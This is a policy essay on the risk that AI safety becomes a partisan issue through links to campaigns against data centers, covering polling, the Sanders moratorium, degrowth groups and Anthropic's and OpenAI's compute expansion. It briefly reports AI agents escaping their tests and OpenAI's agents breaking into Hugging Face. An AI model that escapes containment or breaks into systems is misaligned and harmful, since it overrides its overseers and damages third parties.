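Ruth could be honest with her neighbors and still damage her cause if the campaign led Republicans to see AI safety as something Democrats want. Many advocates fear this because they watched it happen to climate change. It hasn't happened to AI safety so far, since most Republican voters want more rules on AI. But the best-known politicians in the fight over data centers are now Sanders, who wants to halt them, and President Trump, who wants more of them.

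### How climate change became a party issue

Few voters have time to study an unfamiliar policy, so they often judge it by the politicians who support it. Suppose a Republican in Ohio first hears of safety tests for AI models from Sanders. She may decide they are a left-wing idea. Her senator expects a primary challenger to use any vote for testing against him, so he votes no. Even with the seats they won in November, Democrats would need votes from at least four Republican senators to pass most bills on AI models, and then Trump's signature.

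Climate change became a partisan issue over about twenty years. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. In the late 1990s roughly half the people in each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with only about four in ten Republicans, according to Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright's *A Widening Gap* (2008).

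Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after President Clinton's public campaign on the climate for *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate about Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000). National opinion barely moved, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans ended up further apart. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republicans were mostly reacting against prominent Democrats, whose statements on climate appeared often in the news long before many Republican politicians expressed doubts. If they are right, Sanders could put Republicans off AI safety without any Republican leader attacking it.

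Congress then split by party too. In 2009 eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap emissions, which died in the Senate. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history with no Republican votes. They used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to taxes and spending, which excludes most regulation. Advocates of mandatory safety tests couldn't count on that procedure, so losing Republican support would hurt them even more than it hurt the climate movement.

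### Warnings about the Sanders bill

When Sanders announced his moratorium bill in March 2026, some AI safety advocates worried more that it would set back their whole movement than that it would fail to slow AI. They reasoned that the public already associated data centers with water and energy, so people would see a ban as an environmental measure whatever Sanders said about extinction. Part of the technology industry had moved to the right in 2024 in reaction to progressive politics, and it still influenced federal AI policy. The critics expected this part of the industry to use the moratorium as proof that AI regulation was left-wing environmentalism in disguise. Later proposals to limit the largest training runs would then have to overcome that impression. The critics thought the best result would be for the bill to make a pause seem thinkable and then fail.

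Nat Purser made a similar point in Asterisk, though she was less sure what the effect would be. She thinks a bill with no chance of passing matters only for how other politicians respond. A moratorium led by progressives might make people see AI safety as a "left" issue just when it needs support from both parties. Or it might push Republicans to think harder about AI instead of going along with Trump's approach. She also notes that Sanders began his statement on the bill with the environment and electricity costs, moved on to jobs, and only then mentioned the risks of advanced AI.

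She also worries that if only Democratic states and towns copied the moratorium, developers would build in conservative ones. Republican politicians would then have local jobs and tax revenue to defend, much as politicians from coal and oil states did on climate.

A reader replied that the bill was useful because it introduced people worried about jobs or the environment to the dangers of advanced AI while taking their own concerns seriously. The reader compared this to the movement for more housing, which includes developers, free-market libertarians, young renters and socialists, some of whom detest each other. That movement has avoided becoming tied to one party, but its members share a simple goal, which is to let people build. The AI safety movement and the campaigns against data centers have no such simple goal in common.

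### What voters in each party think

The parties differ on data centers, though by less than they came to differ on climate. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 adults in January. On the local question, the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a July poll that Public First ran for Politico, comparing 2024 Harris and Trump voters. *Views of AI and Data Centers*, by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, covers regulation. The table also includes Heatmap's May poll on a moratorium and, in the last row, Annenberg's summer survey.

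| Opinion | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers are mostly bad for the environment | 50% | 31% | 19 |
| They are mostly bad for home energy costs | 44% | 33% | 11 |
| They are mostly bad for quality of life nearby | 37% | 24% | 13 |
| Would oppose one within 3 miles of home | 53% | 33% | 20 |
| Favor a national moratorium | 66% | 55% | 11 |
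| Want more regulation of AI | 63% | 59% | 4 |
| Want more government action on AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The last two rows look contradictory because the Democrats' answers differ. Republicans gave almost the same answer in both. Annenberg asked about the government's record on AI, and some Democrats were probably judging Trump as much as AI policy. So the wider partisan gap doesn't show that Republicans are turning against AI rules.

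The partisan gap Pew found on data centers' environmental impact comes largely from liberal Democrats. Among them, 66% called data centers mostly bad for the environment, compared with 38% of moderate and conservative Democrats, whose views were much closer to Republicans' than to liberal Democrats'. Pew conducted the survey two months before Sanders introduced his bill, so the bill can't have caused the gap, although he had endorsed a moratorium in December.

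Since then, hostility to data centers has grown faster among Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner, but support has fallen among Americans in general. Both parties have been moving in the same direction, whereas on climate, Republican belief stalled or fell while Democratic belief rose. This suggests that Republican voters aren't yet taking their opinion of data centers from Trump.

Opinion about AI itself gives a little more reason to worry. In 2025 Pew found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about AI in daily life, after several years in which Republicans had been more concerned. Trump's enthusiasm for the industry may have reassured some Republicans, though many other things changed over those years.

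Neither party has a clear lead in voters' trust on AI yet. Navigator Research found that 23% of voters trusted Democrats more to handle it and 25% trusted Republicans more. Democrats in Congress had only a slight lead on data centers in February, when *NEW POLLING* (2026) from Climate Power, a group that campaigns for climate policy, found that 48% of voters trusted them to protect their communities from the effects and 43% trusted Republicans in Congress.

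### Politicians are sorting faster than voters

Prominent Republicans besides Governor Abbott and Senator Hawley have backed a pause. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reports that, before the midterms, Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium, and Stacy Garrity, the party's nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a "pause".

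Leading Democrats were more cautious. Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly, none embraced the idea, and about half didn't reply. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, worried that Vice President JD Vance might beat Democrats to a moratorium. Carlson meant this as a warning, but an AI safety advocate should welcome the prospect, since an issue that both parties compete for is much harder to polarize.

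The possible candidates were more willing to talk about data centers than about AI itself. Representatives Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, for example, supported some kind of pause on data centers, but neither office took a position on halting AI. If this continues, data centers could become a Democratic issue while neither party takes up extinction risk. AI safety advocates would then be seen as partisan without gaining allies on extinction risk.

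The election made data centers a more partisan issue. Voters who cared about them mostly chose Democrats, and Abbott lost despite his pause. Republicans could conclude from Texas that they should take up the issue earlier and more seriously, or that it wins votes only for Democrats. Trump makes the second conclusion more tempting, because Republicans who oppose data centers are also opposing him.

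Some campaigners want data centers to be a Democratic issue. In October, Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) said the party had a "golden opportunity" to "win big in November". Since the vote, Sanders has linked opposition to data centers more closely with AI safety. In a Senate speech on December 2, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*, he cited polls in which 70% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities and 81% thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that in January he will reintroduce his bill to ban superintelligence.

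Republican lawmakers have not fully followed Trump on AI models. In 2025 every Republican senator except Thom Tillis voted to remove the House's ban on enforcing state AI laws. That autumn Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill requiring developers to let the Energy Department evaluate their most advanced systems. Both are signs of Republican interest in rules before the campaigns against data centers peaked, though Congress has still passed no such rule.

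Partisanship may not be the main reason Congress leaves popular bills unfinished, since it can also do so when the parties agree. The bipartisan Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns who pays for data centers' power, passed the House but stalled in the Senate, according to MacCarthy and Klaus in *What the New Congress Needs to Do Now on AI Data Centers*.

### Degrowth and the socialist left

Critics can also attack the campaigns by associating them with degrowth, the view that rich economies should deliberately shrink their use of energy and materials. Most Republicans and many Democrats would reject that view. Few residents who speak at county hearings appear to hold it, but some people who write about data centers do.

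The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), a group that wants economies to stop growing, promotes a proposal called the Limits to AI Act. Kirsten Stade's *Beyond a moratorium* (Resilience, 2026) introduces the act with the incidents in which AI agents escaped their tests and the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, then turns to energy, water, air pollution and noise. She says the act would put "meaningful bounds" on the threats to people and nature. AI safety advocates make the first of these arguments too, but CASSE's main objection is to growth itself. Its *Dear AI, It Never Wasn't an "Intelligence Economy"* calls the limits to population and economic growth the debate that matters. Opponents could easily attack an advocate who endorsed the act for siding with an anti-growth group, even if every clause in it about AI were sensible.

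Michael Kwet, who wrote *Digital Degrowth*, is fairly close to Masley on the facts. In Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?*, he points out that golf courses use about as much water as many large data centers, and he doesn't think the footprint of data centers is the main problem with the technology industry. He doesn't oppose moratoriums, but he objects that the Sanders bill "does not think big enough" because it would leave AI in the hands of the same corporations.

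The socialist magazine Jacobin has published articles on both sides. *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* supports the bill and argues that only federal legislation could control the industry. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" and a strategic blunder for the left. It argues that a moratorium would worsen the concentration of wealth that supporters want to stop, and calls instead for democratic control over how AI develops.

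City Journal, published by the conservative Manhattan Institute, pays little attention to such disagreements. It presents the campaigns as a way for "neo-Luddites" and socialists to draw ordinary Americans into left-wing activism, though it never uses the word "degrowth". Its best evidence is an online event in June run by the ecosocialists of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), where the activist Astra Taylor called the cause one of the biggest political opportunities she had seen. DSA members are campaigning against data centers in Seattle, Arizona and Ithaca, New York.

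This shows that organized socialists have joined the movement, which reaches into rural Missouri, but not that they lead it. City Journal itself says the early opposition in Virginia came from local environmental groups and historic preservationists. But critics of climate policy also found that an unpopular minority of its supporters could be more useful to them than typical supporters.

Advocates who join from the left may not find much sympathy for their main concern. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, call fear of AI a moral panic that the companies themselves encourage. They argue that an executive who warns that his product could destroy civilization is advertising its power, and that such warnings distract people from harms that are already happening. This doesn't explain well why scientists such as Hinton, who have no product to sell, also warn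 about AI. Nor does it easily explain Dario Amodei's recent announcement, reported by Common Dreams, that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models because humans could lose control of them. Still, people who accept Luccioni and LaCroix's argument would think AI safety advocates were unwittingly helping the industry that both groups want to restrain.

### The European campaign

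In Europe, the campaign for a moratorium is openly environmental. The Stop Dirty Data Centres coalition has more than 100 member organizations in 15 countries, including Greenpeace UK and several branches of Friends of the Earth, according to TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition*. The coalition wants governments to stop approving large new sites until they have better planning and environmental rules.

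The coalition held about 90 protests in early November. Bulgarian National Television reports that some drew a few dozen people, while the one in Edinburgh drew thousands. Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026) lists the coalition's complaints, which range from housing shortages and heat waves to surveillance and militarization but don't include losing control of AI. A demonstrator in the Netherlands told the Bulgarian broadcaster that he feared large corporations would use AI to strip people of their humanity, but that he didn't fear a *Terminator*-style takeover.

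The campaigners are responding to a European Commission plan to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Beyond Fossil Fuels says in *Big tech/big threat* (2026) that nobody has fully assessed the plan's economic effects. Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues argue in *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (2026) that many existing sites are underused and that new ones would mostly serve American technology companies. They cite Ireland, where data centers used 23% of the country's electricity last year but employ only 0.1% of its workers.

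A party split is less evident in Europe. Norway's grid operator has stopped accepting new data center applications until August 2027, while the government writes a licensing scheme that puts defense, health care and emergency services first. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, comes from a center-right party and wants more European capacity, but she told Reuters that citizens must be able to trust that data centers won't send their energy bills soaring or destroy the environment. Most European parliaments also have several parties that form coalitions, so a cause that begins with the Greens can still enter a government program.

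AI safety advocates would gain little delay from a European halt, because most of the compute for frontier models is in the United States. They might gain more by talking about the risks of advanced AI with the coalition's members, who already want governments to review data centers before approving them. But joining the coalition publicly could cause trouble in America, where Republicans could easily attack a partnership with Greenpeace and Extinction Rebellion.

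### Violence and what it costs

The violence around the campaigns ranges from vandalism to the shots fired into an Indianapolis politician's home in April. City Journal reports that the attacker left a note reading "no data centers", that one activist appeared to justify the shooting, and that another called on people to burn data centers down. Luccioni and LaCroix describe activists who threw balloons filled with acid at a construction site in Amsterdam, and others who vandalized Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and left graffiti reading "BURN THE DATA CENTERS". Then in November about a hundred protesters overran a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam. Microsoft said it understood the strong feelings but did not condone unlawful action. Trespassing is much less serious than gunfire, but a hostile commentator could group the two together.

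In experiments reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics, such as blocking roads and vandalizing property, lowered support for a movement because people identified less with the protesters. This held even for people who already sympathized with the cause. A violent act by an opponent of data centers would therefore probably reduce support in both parties for the campaign and for any AI safety advocates who had joined it.

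A separate radical group might not reduce support for AI safety advocates. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022) that people supported a moderate faction more when another faction in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. The researchers clearly told participants which faction was which. People reading news about a firebomb seldom get that explanation, as PauseAI discovered when reporters found the suspect's messages on its server.

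Even a few attacks could also make the campaign more left-wing, because Republicans who already dislike the protesters' politics would probably find it easier to leave than Democrats would.

### Avoiding a party label

Advocates could work with both parties, as the Future of Life Institute does by collecting endorsements from Bannon and Sanders. Climate campaigners tried something similar. In 2016 two members of Congress from Florida, the Republican Carlos Curbelo and the Democrat Ted Deutch, founded a House climate caucus that admitted members in pairs, one from each party. It grew to include dozens of Republicans, but most of them voted in 2018 for a resolution condemning a carbon tax. Curbelo, who opposed the resolution, lost his seat that November. Republicans were willing to join a group that showed concern, but it couldn't protect them politically when they voted.

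The caucus formed after climate had already polarized, so AI safety advocates might do better by starting now. Humans First's alliance lasted only weeks, which shows how hard it is to keep both sides in one organization. Two separate groups, each with leaders its own side trusts, would probably last longer, but a small movement would have to fund both and accept that neither would talk about AI exactly as the movement wanted.

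Joining only local campaigns carries less partisan risk. In county board elections and ballot measures, voters decide about one site at a time, and the side that wanted limits won nearly everywhere in November, in both Republican and Democratic areas. Local groups also don't need a national figure like Sanders. In Climate Power's poll, 66% of voters trusted their governor to protect them from the effects of data centers, far more than trusted either party in Congress. But a county can't write rules for frontier models. Ruth would help her neighbors and perhaps interest a few of them in AI risk, but someone else would still have to persuade four Republican senators.

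Staying out of the campaigns would keep advocates from being blamed for other people's water statistics and violence. It wouldn't keep them from being associated with Sanders, because he talks about data centers and extinction together. Some advocates want to go further and shift their effort from the left to the right, because they think Democrats need less persuading. But Democrats still need persuading too. They will control both chambers from January and decide which bills get a hearing, and their presidential hopefuls wouldn't say whether they supported a halt to uncontrollable AI.

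Advocates will soon have better evidence of whether AI safety is becoming a partisan issue like climate change. The shift will have begun if Sanders's superintelligence bill attracts only Democratic cosponsors, as the House moratorium bill did, and the share of Republican voters who want more regulation starts to fall from its present 59%.

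## Why do AI developers that stress safety push for more data centers?

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that people could lose control of advanced AI, and both have asked the US government to help them build data centers faster. They say a careful company can influence how others build AI only if its own models are among the best, and the best models need enormous amounts of compute. In September 2026 the heads of both companies also called on the industry to slow down. This complicates the choice for AI safety advocates, some of whom get money or access from people close to these companies.

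### What Anthropic asked Washington for

According to Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), the American AI industry will need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It assumed that a handful of competitors would need similar capacity, which would bring the total for frontier training to 20 to 25 GW.

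The forecast for single sites now looks high. Fairwater Wisconsin, the biggest frontier campus planned for 2028 among those listed earlier, would draw at most about 3.4 GW including cooling, although a company could combine several sites. The forecast for the total looks more realistic, since SemiAnalysis expects American data centers of all kinds to add 38 GW in 2027 alone.

Anthropic wanted the executive branch to use its existing powers to speed up construction. It mainly proposed leasing military and Energy Department land in the West to data center developers. A project there would need a federal environmental review but no state or local zoning permit, and Anthropic added that federal land would protect developers from other restrictions in state law. It also suggested national security exemptions from environmental review, and proposed that the Energy Department, rather than state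 regulators, approve short power lines.

President Trump's order on data center permits, signed the same month, shares some of these ideas, such as offering federal sites and shortening environmental studies, but that doesn't show that Anthropic influenced him. Residents have the most influence over zoning, and Anthropic wanted a way around it. The company did ask officials to choose sites that would do little harm to nearby communities.

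In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, to try to bring new power plants online to match their demand, and to cover price increases where it couldn't. *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) reports that the White House was discussing a similar agreement with large technology companies at the time. Where Anthropic leases capacity in existing data centers, it promised only to explore ways of dealing with its effect on prices, an exception that soon became important.

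### The SpaceX deal

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced on May 6 that the company would use all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates the capacity at 340 MW. Two weeks later SpaceX filed papers for its stock market listing, and a passage from them quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes agreements with Anthropic covering both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. So Anthropic gets all of the first site and an unspecified share of the second.

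Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, and either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg put the total at nearly $45 billion in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic said the Colossus 1 capacity would serve Claude's subscribers, which means inference, but KJZZ reported that Anthropic trains models there.

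The deal ties Anthropic to the dispute over gas turbines. International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* reports that xAI removed the unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1 only after the NAACP's lawyers formally warned that they would sue. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, the NAACP asked a court to stop the turbines at Colossus 2. Because Colossus 1 is an existing data center that someone else owns, it appears to fall under the weaker part of Anthropic's electricity promise.

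SpaceX is one of several suppliers:

| Partner | What the deal covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | Begins in 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of cloud capacity | Not given |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion of American data centers | Not given |
| SpaceX | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | May 2026 to May 2029 |

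The Amazon and Google deals alone could provide about 10 GW, roughly two-thirds of the capacity at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. In November, Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) claimed that Anthropic's planned spending on gas power had given it a larger air pollution footprint than SpaceX. The comparison comes from Climate Power's own tracker, and it is unclear how much of the total comes from plants already running.

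### OpenAI's "compute campuses"

In October, OpenAI (2025) also urged the White House's science office to set a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year, to close what it called the "electron gap" with China. That would be more than twice what the United States added in 2024, by the figures Anthropic cites, though the new capacity would serve the whole economy. OpenAI also praised the Energy Department for moving to streamline the approvals that developers must seek state by state.

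A month earlier, in an infrastructure plan, OpenAI (2025) had called democracy an advantage over China because "infrastructure gets built because people want or need it." Many voters have since made clear that they don't want this infrastructure.

OpenAI was trying to win over residents well before the elections. In January it promised that Stargate, its data center program with Oracle and SoftBank, would not raise other customers' electricity costs, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Microsoft had made a similar promise a week earlier and warned that AI's growth depended on avoiding local opposition. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* quotes the mayor of Abilene, Texas, who expects the campus there to use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day.

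On November 5, two days after the elections, OpenAI published a National Community Compact. It said it had been working on the compact for months, according to Bass (2026), in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*. The company promised to:

- pay the full cost of its electricity and the infrastructure behind it, with financial guarantees in case it cancels a project
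- stop using nondisclosure agreements with public officials
- publish each site's water and electricity use, along with independent noise studies
- use less power at times of peak demand
- set goals for local hiring.

Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as 'compute campuses,' unveils new framework* describes the new name as an apparent response to the opposition. OpenAI also asked states to write similar rules into law, and asked Congress to speed up transmission projects and restore tax incentives for clean electricity.

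These promises address most of the complaints that residents raise at hearings, but the compact applies only to future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres*. The five Stargate sites in the earlier list of frontier campuses are already operating or under construction, and Oracle owns the chips at all five, so the compact probably covers none of them.

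None of the reported promises concerns the models OpenAI will train, so the company could keep them all without giving AI safety advocates anything. The same is true of the Data Center Revolt's demands.

OpenAI also has many other possible sites. It chose five Stargate sites in September 2025 after it and its partners had reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states, according to OpenAI (2025). It has since said it is looking for sites beyond its original 10 GW goal. One of its Ohio projects is partly on land that the Energy Department controls, though OpenAI has promised residents there a compact as well.

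### The case for staying at the frontier

The argument for building assumes that somebody will develop very powerful AI whatever one cautious company does. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wants Anthropic to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that competitors have to match its safety practices. He calls this a "race to the top".

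A company needs frontier models for this strategy. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but calls current ones an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Competitors may also listen more to a company that is ahead of them. When Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, Altman quickly promised to do the same at OpenAI. He probably would not have responded that way to the same proposal from a small research group.

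Altman's promise is the best evidence for Amodei's strategy, but it is only a promise. Musk replied "Dario is right" but didn't commit to any policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

Both companies similarly think the country with the most compute will decide how people use AI, and they want that country to be a democracy. But local campaigns would hardly reduce the American lead in compute, so this argument is a better reason to oppose a long national halt to construction than to help developers avoid a county's zoning board.

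### Does building feed the race?

Critics reply that these companies are speeding up the race they warn about. Before the essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors it could compete for a market worth more than $30 trillion, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't trust the companies competing hardest to regulate themselves.

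In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Bauschard also asks why the American government would still be able to control AI if it did become that powerful, which is a hard question for Amodei because he has warned about loss of control himself.

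Under a deal with SpaceX, a competitor, Anthropic will pay $15 billion a year, more than the $12.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates the Colossus 1 data center cost to build. The money helps pay for SpaceX's next model, Grok 5, which is in training at Colossus 2, according to SpaceX's filing. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic criticized the release of Grok 5's predecessor, Grok 4, without published safety tests.

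Anthropic could point out that SpaceX can't train Grok on chips it has rented out. But SpaceX hopes to build about 13 GW of capacity in 2027, nearly 40 times that of Colossus 1, so the rental income is probably worth more to its AI program than the chips it gave up.

### Slowing down while building

Amodei became convinced last summer that the industry had to slow down. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. His plan would start with outside evaluators. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities improve, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

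This plan is partly compatible with building more data centers. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training", and a company that trained new models more slowly would still need compute to serve customers and study its existing models. Anthropic's request for 50 GW came more than a year before the essay, so it may not reflect his present view.

But Anthropic justified nearly half of those 50 GW by the size of future training runs. When it announced the Fluidstack investment, Amodei said the sites would "help us build more capable AI systems". If developers slowed down as he now proposes, they shouldn't need 5 GW for a single training run as soon as previously planned.

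Slowing training while building data centers at full speed would also create a compute overhang, though a smaller one than stopping training completely would. Any company that broke the agreement would already have the data centers to race ahead. Delaying construction as well would make the agreement safer.

Evaluators with employee-like access could in principle check how much of a company's compute goes to training, which no county can do from outside. That would help only if the companies had agreed to a limit, and so far they haven't. Anthropic has expressed interest in a longer-term plan to work with SpaceX on several gigawatts of computing in orbit, which would be difficult to inspect.

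More recently, Anthropic said it was halting development of its most advanced models, which is stronger evidence than the essay that it intends to slow down. It is unclear whether it has also cut back its plans for data centers. Anthropic could answer most of the charge of inconsistency by publishing a new estimate of how much power it wants and how much of that is for training.

### Money and access

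The developers and their leaders are also spending on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, the network that supports candidates who favor AI. Anthropic said in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action (unconnected to the polling firm Public First), which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. So a candidate who supports safety rules may get help from a company that wants many more data centers. It is unclear whether Public First Action has taken a position on data centers.

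Some advocates also have financial ties to the industry. The foundation Coefficient Giving funds much of the work on AI safety and has given grants to CAIS. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. CAIS's new president, Devin Kim, used to be a leader at xAI. None of this shows that anyone changed their position on data centers to please a developer.

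Other groups depend on access to AI companies. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the kind of organization he wants working inside the companies. METR could hardly do that work without their cooperation, and it would look less neutral if it campaigned against their data centers. So it has a good reason to stay out of these campaigns even if no company asks it to.

Advocates could also lose Anthropic's support on legislation. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It might be less willing to help a group that blocked one of its data centers pass the next such law, though it is unclear whether the company would react that way.

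Staying out of the campaigns can also make people distrust a safety group. A resident who learns that the group gets its money from an investor in Anthropic, and that Anthropic wants tens of gigawatts of new data centers, may assume that the group is protecting the company, especially if the resident already believes that warnings about extinction are a form of advertising. The group may have different reasons, such as PauseAI Global's worry about its reputation, but it would have to explain them.

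The problem is smallest for groups that are independent of the developers. Stop the AI Race protested outside Anthropic's office, and MIRI's leaders favor shutting down the company's largest data centers, so neither is likely to be mistaken for an ally of the industry. The problem is largest for people who work at the companies, since an Anthropic engineer who spoke against one of its campuses at a county hearing would be publicly opposing her employer.

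People with these ties can still use them to ask Anthropic to extend its electricity promise to the sites it leases and to withdraw its request for a way around local zoning. They could also ask OpenAI to add safety audits to its compact. Ruth's neighbors would never get a meeting with either company, but some AI safety advocates could.
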